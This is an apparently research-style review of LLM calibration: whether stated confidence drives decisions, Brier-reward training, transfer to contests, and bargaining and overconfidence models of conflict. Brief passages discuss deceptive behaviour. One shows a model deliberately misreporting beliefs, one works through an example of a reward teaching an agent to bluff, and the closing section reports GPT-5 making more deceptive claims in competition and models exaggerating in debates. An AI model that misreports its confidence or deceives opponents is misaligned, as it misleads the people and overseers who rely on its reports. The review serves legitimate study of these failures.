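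A high threshold could also mean that the model discounts its own estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell a lot while its stated estimates fell only a little, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as strong risk aversion. But a model would behave the same way if it had learned from its record that it succeeds only 50% of the time when it states 70%.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, got a much less encouraging result by varying the stakes. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, could answer exam questions or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining scored 0. Answering is worthwhile when confidence is at least

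λ / (1 + λ),

which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The models kept answering almost everything whatever the penalty. On a very hard set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano's average confidence was 51%, but its choices followed the rule only 19% of the time. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

Applying the rule for the models, using their stated confidence, improved all ten scores in these high-penalty tests. But every score was still below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. Most of the improvement probably came from abstaining more, and the models were still too confident on the questions the rule let them answer.

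These findings are compatible. The stakes in the contracts never changed, so Barkan and colleagues could test only whether models accepted more often when their estimates were higher. Wang and colleagues tested whether models required more confidence before answering when mistakes had worse consequences, and found that the models did not. An agent with both habits would fight more readily when it estimated better chances of winning, but just as readily when defeat would be catastrophic as when it would do little harm. Still, training encourages models to answer exam questions, so they may be more willing to turn down a contract or a fight than to leave a question unanswered.

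*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that confidence influences decisions. The researchers had models answer 1,000 factual questions, then repeated the questions with the option to abstain. GPT-4o's initial confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, predicted abstention much better than the difficulty of the question did. A curve fitted to these choices showed that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. Each extra 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

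They then altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B by adding or subtracting a pattern associated with high confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the lowest setting and 7% at the highest, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59% to 54%. This shows that altering the model's internal activity can change its decisions without adding much to its knowledge. But the researchers built the pattern by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining with cases where it preferred answering only weakly, so the pattern may have acted partly on the choice itself and not only on confidence in the answer.

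None of these experiments involves an opponent. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters had opponents and chose how much to stake, but they could not decline to debate. When their private notes contained a numerical estimate, the bet did not match it in 9% of cases between different models, 18% in ordinary self-play and 20% when opponents could see the bets. Most of these bets matched the private estimate, but a contest that the agent could decline would be a stronger test.

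### Inferring a belief from choices

An experimenter can also work backwards from choices to a belief, without asking for a percentage. A bet that gains g points if the agent wins and loses l if it doesn't is worth taking when its chance of winning is above l / (g + l). Offering different bets to fresh copies of the agent narrows down the belief:

| Gain if it wins | Loss if it doesn't | Chance needed | The agent's choice |
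|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Accepts |
| 2 | 3 | 60% | Accepts |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | Declines |

If the agent cares only about its average gain, these choices imply a win estimate between 60% and 75%. If it had stated 85%, it may have exaggerated, or it may dislike losses. The experimenter can tell which by offering bets on a ball drawn from a bag in which 85 of 100 balls are red. An agent that also declines to risk 3 points to gain 1 on a red ball dislikes losses, and its stated win estimate may be sincere.

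Real choices are noisier than this, so Smolin and Wilder infer a belief from many answers at once. For each case, they assume a single hidden belief z between 0 and 1. The chance that the model says yes to question j is

1 / (1 + e^−(a_j + b_j × ln(z / (1 − z)))).

Here a_j sets how readily the model answers yes to that question, and b_j sets how strongly the answer depends on the belief. Both are estimated from other cases. The threshold is the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely. If all the answers depend on one belief, the z inferred from some of them should predict the rest.

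In addition to Werewolf, Smolin and Wilder studied decisions about screening patients for kidney disease and forecasts of social science experiments, with 16 questions about each case. In the most capable models, the inferred belief correctly ordered pairs of held-out answers about 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing for a second hidden belief did not improve the predictions. Weaker models were less predictable. Framing a decision as a bet also shifted their thresholds, so a belief inferred from a weak model's bets may partly reflect the framing.

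Other studies show how much wording can matter. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma to abstain whenever its confidence was below a set threshold. With the original wording, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. With the best of 20 paraphrases, it always abstained when the threshold was 100%. Asking a model to name fair odds may be even less reliable than offering it a bet. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 for 81% of its answers to a short version of the question.

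*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that does not require knowing how a model values gains and losses. If a stated estimate contains everything the model knows about the outcome, the model's choice should add no information about that outcome. Suppose an agent says 60% before each of 100 contests and chooses to fight in 50 of them. If it would win 35 of the contests it chose and only 25 of the others, its choices contain information that its estimates left out. To run this test, the experimenter must also play out the contests the agent declined.

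Yamin and colleagues applied the test to medical diagnosis, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. They tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four conditions. In all 16 combinations, the decision contained information missing from the stated probability. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama.

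They also checked whether higher stated probabilities went with decisions that suited a sick patient. This clearly held in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly failed in one, with Llama. The stronger models' stated probabilities were therefore a useful but incomplete guide to their decisions. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model could still pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

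### When a better estimate would change the decision

If an agent acts only when its estimate is above some threshold, correcting the estimate changes its decision only if the estimate crosses that threshold. An agent that fights when it puts its chance of winning above 60% will still fight if its estimate falls from 80% to 65%, but not if it falls to 55%. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, estimates fell modestly while the number of accepted contracts fell sharply, presumably because many of the estimates were close to the threshold.

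Correcting only the estimate can also make decisions worse. Suppose an agent always overestimates its chance of success by 20 points and accepts a contract only when its estimate is above 70%. It then accepts exactly the contracts with a true chance above 50%, which is the most profitable policy when gains and losses are equal. If training removes the overestimate but leaves the threshold at 70%, the agent will turn down every contract with a true chance between 50% and 70%. The experimenter therefore needs to measure the threshold as well as the estimate.

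If an agent ignores the stakes, as Wang and colleagues' models did, a more accurate estimate may not improve its decisions by itself. A separate program could apply the decision rule to the agent's estimate, but only where someone can specify what winning and losing are worth. The program would also need accurate estimates, as the negative scores in that experiment show.

Training could also lower the estimate an agent reports without changing whatever guides its choices, since Yamin and colleagues found that the two don't fully match. To check for this, a researcher can give the agent the same choices between fighting and settling before and after training, without asking for an estimate, and count how many of its decisions change.

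## Training calibration and testing whether it carries over to contests

Researchers have mostly used trivia, exam and mathematics questions to train models to give better estimates. A program can check each answer to these questions, and nobody is competing. The training works well on the kind of question it uses, but there is only indirect evidence on whether it would also correct a model's estimate of its chance of beating an opponent.

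### Training that rewards sounding sure

Some overconfidence comes from the way companies train chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Training then pushes the chatbot towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models give higher ratings to confident wording, whether or not the response is good. The researchers added random confidence scores to the ends of otherwise identical responses. The reward models consistently rated the copy with a score of 7 to 10 higher than the one with 0 to 3, even when the test set marked the response as the worse of a pair. Chatbots seem to develop the same bias. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, two models' confidence ratings varied widely before preference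 training and were mostly near the top of the scale after it.

Leng and colleagues then fine-tuned a reward model to give higher scores for high confidence on the better response and for low confidence on the worse one. Trained with this reward model, Llama 3 8B had an ECE 6.4 points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher on school mathematics than after ordinary preference training.

Preference training could inflate win estimates in the same way, because a reward model scores the estimate without information about who will win. Leng and colleagues tested only confidence in answers. An experimenter could test for inflated win estimates by comparing a model's estimates in self-play before and after preference training.

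Training on problems with checkable answers creates a different incentive, because a model usually earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It loses no reward by guessing when it has a 5% chance of being right, or by claiming to be sure of the guess.

### Fine-tuning on measured accuracy

One remedy is to show a model how often it is right. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model every question ten times and recorded its most common answer and how many attempts gave that answer. Agreement between attempts is a useful sign of accuracy but overstates it, because a model can make the same mistake every time. They therefore measured how often the most common answer was correct across all questions with the same level of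 agreement. On a set of expert-level exam questions, agreement in eight attempts out of ten might mean an accuracy of only 35%.

The researchers set the target confidence to that accuracy, plus or minus up to 5 points of random noise. They then fine-tuned the model to reply with its most common answer and the target confidence. The noise made the model use a wider range of numbers but had no measurable effect on calibration. After training, the model needed only one attempt to give an answer and an estimate.

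On school mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04, and its AUROC rose from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.76. Its accuracy hardly changed, as expected, because the training used its own answers.

The starting error of 0.75 was measured on questions that were unusually hard for the model, because the researchers had removed from both the training and test sets many of the questions on which all ten attempts agreed. Much of the improvement in ECE could have come from the model learning that it usually got such questions wrong. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that it learned which ones it would get right.

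Calibration depended on the step that converts agreement into accuracy. When the researchers skipped it and trained the model to report agreement directly, ECE on the mathematics questions was 0.37 instead of 0.04, although AUROC was slightly higher. The model can learn from its own answers which questions it is more likely to get wrong, but it needs an answer key to learn how far to lower its confidence.

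### Why the Brier reward favours honesty

The other main method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence p, and rewarded it with

correct − (p − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the average reward is

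q − [q(1 − q) + (p − q)²] = q² − (p − q)².

Misreporting its confidence lowers the model's expected score, because the last term is zero only when p equals q. Choosing a worse answer also lowers it, because q² rises with q. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% earns 0.36 on average, and reporting 90% earns 0.27.

The reward needs both parts, because a player rewarded only on the Brier part could resign every game, forecast certain defeat and get a perfect score. Under the full reward, that strategy gets zero, which is less than a player with any chance of winning can expect from playing and forecasting honestly.

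Not every proper scoring rule avoids this problem. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes without limit, can make it advantageous to give wrong answers. Suppose an honest player gets 1 for a win plus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. In an even contest, it averages 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. It would score 0 if it lost on purpose and predicted the loss with certainty. Under this rule, trying to win gives a higher average score only if the chance of winning is above about 65%.

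In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same reward from decisions about whether to answer. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1, so answering has the higher expected reward if the chance of being right is above t. A model that reports confidence p answers whenever p is at least t. Its average reward over all t from 0 to 1 is 2p − p² when its answer is right and −p² when it is wrong, which is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward.

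The same calculation works for conflict if fighting replaces answering and settling replaces abstaining. The Brier reward is then the payoff an agent would get by acting on its win estimate across a whole range of settlement offers.

Wu and colleagues first tried to train the model to make the decision directly, by stating t in the prompt and basing the reward on it. The model's refusals hardly changed with t, much as Wang and colleagues' models did not respond to the penalty for a wrong answer. It worked much better to train the model's estimate and then apply a simple rule to make the decision.

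More recent methods build on this reward. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) also subtracts the Brier score from a reward for correctness, and uses the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has the model give one estimate before it starts thinking and another after it has answered. The first is scored against the model's success rate over repeated attempts, and the second against whether that particular answer was right. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut ECE on mathematics by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single estimate.

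The equivalent in a contest would be to score an agent's opening estimate against its win rate over many games with the same opponent, and a late estimate against the result of that game. Scoring the opening estimate against a single result would in principle reward the same estimate, but with much more noise.

### From familiar questions to new subjects

The easiest test of transfer uses the same kind of question on new subjects. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on a mixture of exam questions, school mathematics and trivia, then tested it on common misconceptions, medicine and law. They also trained a version to compare questions as well as rate its confidence in single answers.

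| Test | ECE: untrained | Single answers | Both tasks | AUROC: untrained | Single answers | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Training on single answers cut ECE by an average of only 0.03 in the new subjects, compared with 0.57 on the kinds of question used in training. This comparison exaggerates how much of the benefit was lost, because the untrained model was much less overconfident in the new subjects and had less room to improve. But training made calibration worse on misconceptions, possibly because a model that has learned to lower its confidence on unusually hard questions goes too far on easier ones. AUROC improved in all three subjects, so the model's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones,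 even where its overall confidence became less accurate.

Damani and colleagues found better transfer with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be uncertain. They then tested it on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

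| Training | ECE: HotpotQA | ECE: other sets | AUROC: HotpotQA | AUROC: other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Almost all of the improvement in discrimination carried over to the other sets. Calibration improved there too, but an average error of 21 points is still large. In a contest where each side loses 10% of the prize by fighting, two agents that each overrated their chances by that much would find no deal that both preferred to fighting.

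Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the instructions. Telling the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number lowered its ECE on the other sets from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.26 even without this analysis. Training might therefore improve debaters' calibration more than the prompts that Prasad and Nguyen tried, if its effect carries over to debates at all.

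One of Damani and colleagues' checks closely resembles adding up two opponents' win estimates. A model may give different answers when asked the same question several times. Only one can be right, so its confidence in them should total no more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the trained model's totals were close to 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they were above 100%, though closer to it than those of the model trained only for correctness. Training reduced this inconsistency but did not eliminate it, even though the task involved no opponent.

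### From maths to facts, and from rating to comparing

Mathematics and factual recall are further apart, because a model can check a calculation but often can't check a date it recalls. Wu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B only on mathematics, then tested it on obscure factual questions from SimpleQA. The model's calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70.

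This is good evidence of transfer, although the model answered only about 6% of the questions correctly, so almost any reduction in confidence would have improved its calibration. The higher AUROC shows that it also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its calibration error was level only with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although Wu and colleagues describe its calibration as comparable with that of leading models. Grok 4's error was 0.31 and GPT-5's was 0.10.

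Damani and colleagues also found that mathematics training reduced ECE on five sets of other questions, from 0.45 to 0.25. A version that first learned from written examples of uncertainty analysis reached 0.18, but its accuracy on those questions was 44%, compared with 51% for the version without the examples. A better-calibrated agent could therefore be a worse player, so an experimenter has to measure its win rate again after training.

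Results from models' internal activity are less consistent. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict, from a model's activity just after it read a question, whether it would answer correctly. The probes also worked on other sets of knowledge questions, and were better predictors than the model's stated confidence. But *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that such signals were harder to read in mathematical reasoning. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that predictors trained on one set of questions worked on other sets in the same field but did substantially worse when moved from facts to mathematics. These findings don't contradict those of Wu and colleagues, who retrained the model itself rather than training predictors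 to read an unchanged one. But they suggest that models may not have one general signal of likely success that would also apply in contests.

Steyvers and colleagues' comparison task is closer to choosing which contest to enter. They showed the model two questions and asked which it was more likely to answer correctly. Training it to rate its confidence in single answers did not improve these choices, and training it on the choices did not improve its single ratings. This is surprising, since a model with an accurate estimate for each question could pick the question with the higher estimate.

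Training on both tasks produced better ratings than training on single answers alone, as the first table shows. It also made GPT-4.1-mini better at comparing questions in new subjects, raising the share of pairs in which the model picked the question with the more consistent answers from 67% to 73%. For Llama 3.1 70B, training on both tasks improved the ratings but reduced this share from 69% to 66%, compared with training on the choice alone.

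If rating one question and comparing two questions are partly separate skills, we have little reason to assume that either will help a model compare itself with an opponent. Both tasks involve only the model's own chance of success.

### Agents trained on how their tasks ended

Training an agent on the outcomes of long tasks comes closer to a contest. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. At every step, the agent chose an action and estimated its chance of eventually completing the task. It attempted each task six times and received a Brier reward for each estimate, based on whether that attempt succeeded. Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different rewards.

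ECE across all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but they were shorter than the failures, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. As Hathidara points out, much of the improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded. An agent that gave an estimate of 6% at every step would have had an ECE close to zero without using any information about the task.

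Discrimination improved less. AUROC, measured over the first three steps of each attempt, rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A control version, rewarded for completing tasks and for writing its confidence in the right format, reached 0.71. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

These figures combine an agent's ability to tell which tasks it tends to fail with its ability to tell whether its present attempt at a task is going better than its other attempts. Hathidara then separated the two and found that the first accounts for the improvement in ALFWorld. Before training, the agent said exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one check. After training, its first estimates partly separated the tasks it would complete from those it would fail. It showed no clear improvement in telling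 good attempts from bad ones at the same task, although only 7 to 13 tasks per version were suitable for this comparison.

In TextWorld, another text-based game, early estimates did get better at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. But Hathidara trained the agent again in TextWorld, so the result shows that the method works in a second setting, not that calibration carried over from the first.

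In a contest, the equivalent abilities are knowing which opponents one can beat and knowing whether the current game is going well. An agent that learned only the first could choose its opponents sensibly but fail to notice when it was losing.

The form of the confidence reward made little difference to AUROC in Hathidara's tests on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Six confidence rewards produced AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without one. Hathidara labels only three of the six as proper scoring rules. The other three may have produced badly calibrated confidence estimates, which AUROC would not show.

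### What an opponent changes

Unlike a factual question, a chess game gets harder as the opponent gets better, and a model's own reasoning may not show how good the opponent is. Steyvers and colleagues' training relies on whether a model's answers agree with each other, but a chess player could choose the same move ten times out of ten and still lose to someone who sees further ahead.

An experimenter could build a comparable target for contests by running the same match-up repeatedly and using the share of wins. Ten games are far too few because the margin of error for a win rate near 50% is about 31 percentage points, so the experimenter would have to run more games or pool similar match-ups.

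A model that improves at mathematics should become more confident in its answers to mathematics questions. But a model that improves at a contest should still estimate a 50% chance of winning in self-play, because its copy has improved just as much.

Opponents also react to what the agent does. An agent trained against a program that always plays the same way may learn only its win rate against that program. If the next opponent adapts to the agent's habits, that win rate will be a poor estimate of the agent's chances.

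The possibility of bluffing can undermine the reward itself. The Brier reward favours honesty only if stating a number does not affect the result. Suppose the opponent sees the estimate and plays more timidly against a confident agent, so that the agent's chance of winning is 0.4 + 0.2p when it states p. If it says 50%, it wins 50% of the time and is perfectly calibrated. Its average reward is

2p(0.4 + 0.2p) − p²,

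which is highest when p is about 67%. At that point it wins only 53% of the time. The reward has taught the agent to overstate its chances by more than 13 points, because the extra wins are worth more than the lost accuracy. Training on contests should therefore use private estimates.

### A test that blanket caution would fail

No study found so far trains a model on factual questions and then tests its win estimates. Joshi's Regent Chess experiments are among the closest, but they measured existing models' beliefs during a game without training the models. Such a study would take fairly little work, because the training methods and the contests already exist.

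It needs several versions of the same model:

| Training | What the version is for |
|---|---|
| None | Measures the original error |
| Questions with answers but no confidence | Shows what fine-tuning does by itself |
| Questions with shuffled confidence targets | Shows what learning to give lower numbers does |
| Questions with the correct confidence targets | Tests factual calibration training |
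| The same, plus choosing between two questions | Tests joint training |
| Results of other games | Tests training on contests directly |

The second version is necessary because fine-tuning can change calibration unpredictably. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure. Ordinary fine-tuning made the confidence measure less useful for ranking outputs by quality in 112 combinations and more useful in 104. The paper's measures came from word probabilities and repeated answers rather than stated percentages, which could well shift too.

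The third version uses the same targets as the fourth but assigns them to the wrong questions. This keeps the average target the same while removing any information a target contains about its question. The third version can therefore learn to lower its confidence overall, but not which questions call for lower confidence.

Each version should play copies of itself, opponents it usually beats and opponents that usually beat it. The experimenter should ask a private copy for its chance of winning before the first move and again at fixed points in the game. The prompt should name the opponent and list its results against other players, but not state the odds. The test games should not appear in any version's training, so the invented board games that Collins and colleagues used would be suitable.

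Self-play alone could give a badly misleading result. Suppose a model estimates its chance of winning at 75% whoever it plays, and training just lowers every estimate by 25 percentage points. The table compares this with other possible results of training, using a weaker opponent that the model beats 80% of the time and a stronger one that it beats 20% of the time.

| Result of training | Self-play estimate | Against weaker / stronger | Brier score in self-play | Brier score in unequal games | Sensitivity |
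|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 75% | 75% / 75% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Lowers every number | 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Learns a little about opponents | 50% | 60% / 40% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Judges opponents well but stays 15 points too high | 65% | 95% / 35% | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Becomes accurate | 50% | 80% / 20% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1 |

Sensitivity is how much the estimate changes between the two opponents, divided by how much the win rate changes:

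(estimate against weaker − estimate against stronger) / (win rate against weaker − win rate against stronger).

The model that lowers every number gets the same perfect score on the self-play test as the accurate model. In unequal games, its estimates are 30 points too low against the weaker opponent and 30 points too high against the stronger one. These errors cancel out, so its average estimate looks right, but its sensitivity of 0 reveals the problem. The model that is always 15 points too high fails the self-play test but would be much better at choosing whom to fight.

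This test does not need an enormous sample. With 400 games per pairing, the margin of error for a win rate near 80% is about 4 points. If each version gives 200 independent estimates per pairing, and those estimates vary as much as the debaters' bets did, the margin of error for the difference between two average estimates is about 3 points. In the example above, that margin equals about 0.05 on the sensitivity scale, ignoring uncertainty in the win rates.

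The comparison between correct and shuffled targets is the most informative. If both lower self-play estimates equally and neither raises sensitivity, factual training has only taught the model to be cautious. If the correct targets raise sensitivity more, part of what the model learned about judging its own knowledge has carried over to judging an opponent. If only the version trained on other games improves, developers would need to train on contests.

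The existing evidence suggests that training will probably lower agents' estimates without making them much more sensitive to their actual chances. Hathidara's agent mainly learned how rarely it succeeded, and Steyvers and colleagues' training on single answers didn't help with comparing two questions. But sensitivity might improve more than expected, because Wu and colleagues found that training on mathematics helped a model recognise which obscure facts it knew. All these results come from small or older models, so the experiment should include at least one current model that outsiders can fine-tune.

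Repeating the games with the estimates visible to the opponent would show whether a version that is accurate in private still bluffs in public.

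## Judging whether accurate estimates would make agents less prone to conflict

Even if training teaches agents to estimate their chances of winning accurately, they might still fight as often as before. We might expect fewer fights because, in the bargaining model, too much combined optimism leaves no deal that both sides prefer to fighting. The mock lawsuits offer some support, since far more students settled after listing the weaknesses of their own case.

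But this argument applies only to estimates that are too high, and correcting a pessimist can start a fight. In the earlier example based on Slantchev and Tarar's model, a proposer divides 100 with an opponent who wins 70% of wars if strong and 40% if weak, and war costs each side 10. Offering 60 satisfies both kinds of opponent, while offering 30 satisfies only the weak kind. The low offer pays on average if the proposer puts the chance of a strong opponent below

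(0.7 − 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 60%.

Suppose half of all opponents are strong, but the proposer thinks 70% are. It puts its chance of winning at 39%, offers 60 and never fights. If training corrects its estimate to the true 45%, it will switch to offering 30, and half of its negotiations will end in war.

### Can well-calibrated sides fight over optimism?

The theorem behind the dice game applies beyond the game. Fey and Ramsay consider all the situations in which two rational sides would both choose war. Averaged over those situations, each side must expect more from fighting than from settling, after subtracting the costs of fighting. But over the same situations, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100%, and so do their shares of a settlement. Once the costs are subtracted, fighting gives the two sides less in total than settling, so at least one of them should have settled.

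The theorem still holds if players ignore bad news. It can fail if they start with different beliefs that no private information explains, which is roughly the case when an agent overrates itself before seeing any evidence.

Slantchev and Tarar objected that the theorem assumes either side can impose peace. They illustrate this with a game in which a side that likes the status quo can answer every rejection with a new offer, so war never happens and the status quo never changes. A side that holds 20 and could expect 40 from fighting still gets only 20. In their own model, where a rejected offer means war, fighting breaks out exactly when both sides are optimistic, meaning that the proposer thinks the opponent is unlikely enough to be strong that it risks a low offer, and the opponent is in fact strong.

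How much calibration can reduce conflict therefore depends on the rules. If either agent can call off a fight, optimism can cause fights mainly through bias, and accurate estimates should prevent those fights. If one agent can start a fight alone, accurate estimates remove only the fights caused by bias. A developer could require both agents to confirm before a dispute escalates, but this would favour whichever side already holds more.

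Better information for one side can even increase the number of wars. In an example from Fey and Ramsay's later paper, each country has a new weapon, a defence against it, or neither, with equal probability. The weapon wins 90% of the time against a country with neither but loses 70% of the time to the defence, and all other match-ups are even. Peace gives each side a payoff of 50, and we assume that war reduces each side's payoff by 5.

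| Who knows what the other side has | Pairings that end in war |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 5 of 9 |
| One side | 7 of 9 |
| Both sides | 4 of 9 |

When neither side knows what the other has, countries with the weapon attack and countries with the defence do not. A country with the defence would beat an average opponent 57% of the time, which would make war worth 52, more than peace. But an opponent with the weapon will attack anyway, so the country's decision matters only against opponents without the weapon. It beats those half the time, which makes war worth less than peace.

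If one side learns what the other has, it stops using the weapon against countries that can defend themselves, so its restraint no longer shows that it is unarmed. An uninformed country with the defence then goes back to expecting a 57% chance of winning and attacks. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that where both sides are optimistic but at peace, fully informing one of them, so that only the other remains optimistic, produces war.

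Every estimate in this example is perfectly calibrated. Some wars remain when both sides are informed because the game fixes the settlement at an even split. If the countries could adjust the split to match the odds, they could settle in all nine pairings.

Other work also suggests that uncertainty sometimes prevents war. Fey finds in a separate model that rational learning can raise the risk of war, because new information changes what each side demands as well as how sure it is. According to Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied real conflicts and found that states tend to stay out of wars whose outcome is uncertain.

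### When overconfidence pays

An accurate agent may also do worse than an overconfident one. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2009) model two individuals who can each claim a resource worth r. If both claim it, they fight, which lowers each one's payoff by c, and the more capable one wins the resource.

| | Opponent claims | Opponent does not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, as the more capable side | r − c | r |
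| Claim, as the less capable side | −c | r |
| Do not claim | 0 | 0 |

Each individual claims the resource if it believes it is more capable than its opponent. It may overrate itself and may also misjudge its opponent.

A simple version shows why bias can help. Suppose players misjudge the gap in capability by a fixed amount, half the time in their own favour and half the time against, and that gaps of all sizes are equally common. One player becomes slightly overconfident while the rest stay unbiased. It now makes two kinds of claim that it would previously have passed up:

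- Some are against weaker opponents that it had overrated. It wins any fight with them, and they claim the resource only half the time, so these claims earn r − c/2 on average.
- The others are against stronger opponents. They always claim the resource too, so the player loses c.

The two kinds are equally common, so slight overconfidence pays if (r − c/2) − c is above zero, which means

r / c > 3/2.

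For a resource worth 100, two such claims produce a combined gain of 25 if a fight costs 50, and a combined loss of 20 if it costs 80.

Overconfidence helps in the model only because players also misjudge their opponents. If they judged opponents correctly, an overconfident player's extra claims would all be against stronger players who fight back, and overconfidence would only lead to losses. Training agents to tell strong opponents from weak ones could therefore reduce the benefit of overconfidence. The model also leaves out bargaining, since the players cannot share the resource. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) added bluffing in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* and found that overconfidence and bluffing can spread together, although overconfidence may harm the player who has it.

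Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, tested overconfidence in a simulated war among many states. Fifty states started on a grid of 900 provinces. When deciding whether to attack, each multiplied its own resources by a fixed confidence factor but saw its neighbours' resources correctly. A state with a factor of 4 facing an equal would think it held 80% of their combined resources. In each round, states picked the neighbour they were most likely to beat and attacked if they put their chance above 50%. The two states' real resources then determined the odds, and the winner took a province.

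The typical state started out unbiased, but overconfident states came to dominate in all 162 listed combinations of settings, with final median confidence factors between 1.05 and 3.09. Extremely overconfident states did badly.

Johnson and colleagues give three reasons why overconfident states did well. First, these states fought more often, so although many were destroyed, a few won several wars in a row and grew too large to stop. The researchers compare fighting more often to buying more lottery tickets. Second, overconfident states were more likely to attack a weak neighbour at the same time as another state, which forced the neighbour to divide its defences. Third, the result depended on the odds states required before attacking. If they required much better than even odds, unbiased states passed up wars they would probably have won, and overconfidence made up for this caution. If states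 attacked at worse than even odds, underconfident ones did better.

Overconfident states had less of an advantage when war caused greater losses. The main results assume that states lose only territory by fighting and cannot negotiate. The simulation shows which trait survives, but not how most states with that trait fare. An overconfident state picked at random might well have been destroyed.

### Selecting agents for winning

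A developer who runs many agents, copies the winners and discards the losers would recreate some of these conditions, especially if losing a contest does the developer little harm. No published study appears to have tested whether language models selected this way come to overrate their chances.

The closest experiment, an arithmetic task in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), used populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their instructions. The agents were not told the market's rules and received no feedback. Those that went bankrupt were replaced by agents with reworded copies of the most profitable agents' instructions. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds in a market that fined wrong answers, but fell from 37% to 10% in one that charged for the length of responses and ignored errors. When agents were removed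 at random, accuracy ended at 67%, so the rewording did not cause the fall.

Selection changed response length even though the second market neither rewarded nor punished it, because shorter responses were also less accurate. A tournament that selects for winning could change agents' win estimates in the same way if confident agents enter more contests.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had models compete for contracts and revise their own strategies. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after one revision, and the share of its turns containing deceptive claims rose from 64% to 78%. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) similarly reports that models in a group debate exaggerate more when told they are competing.

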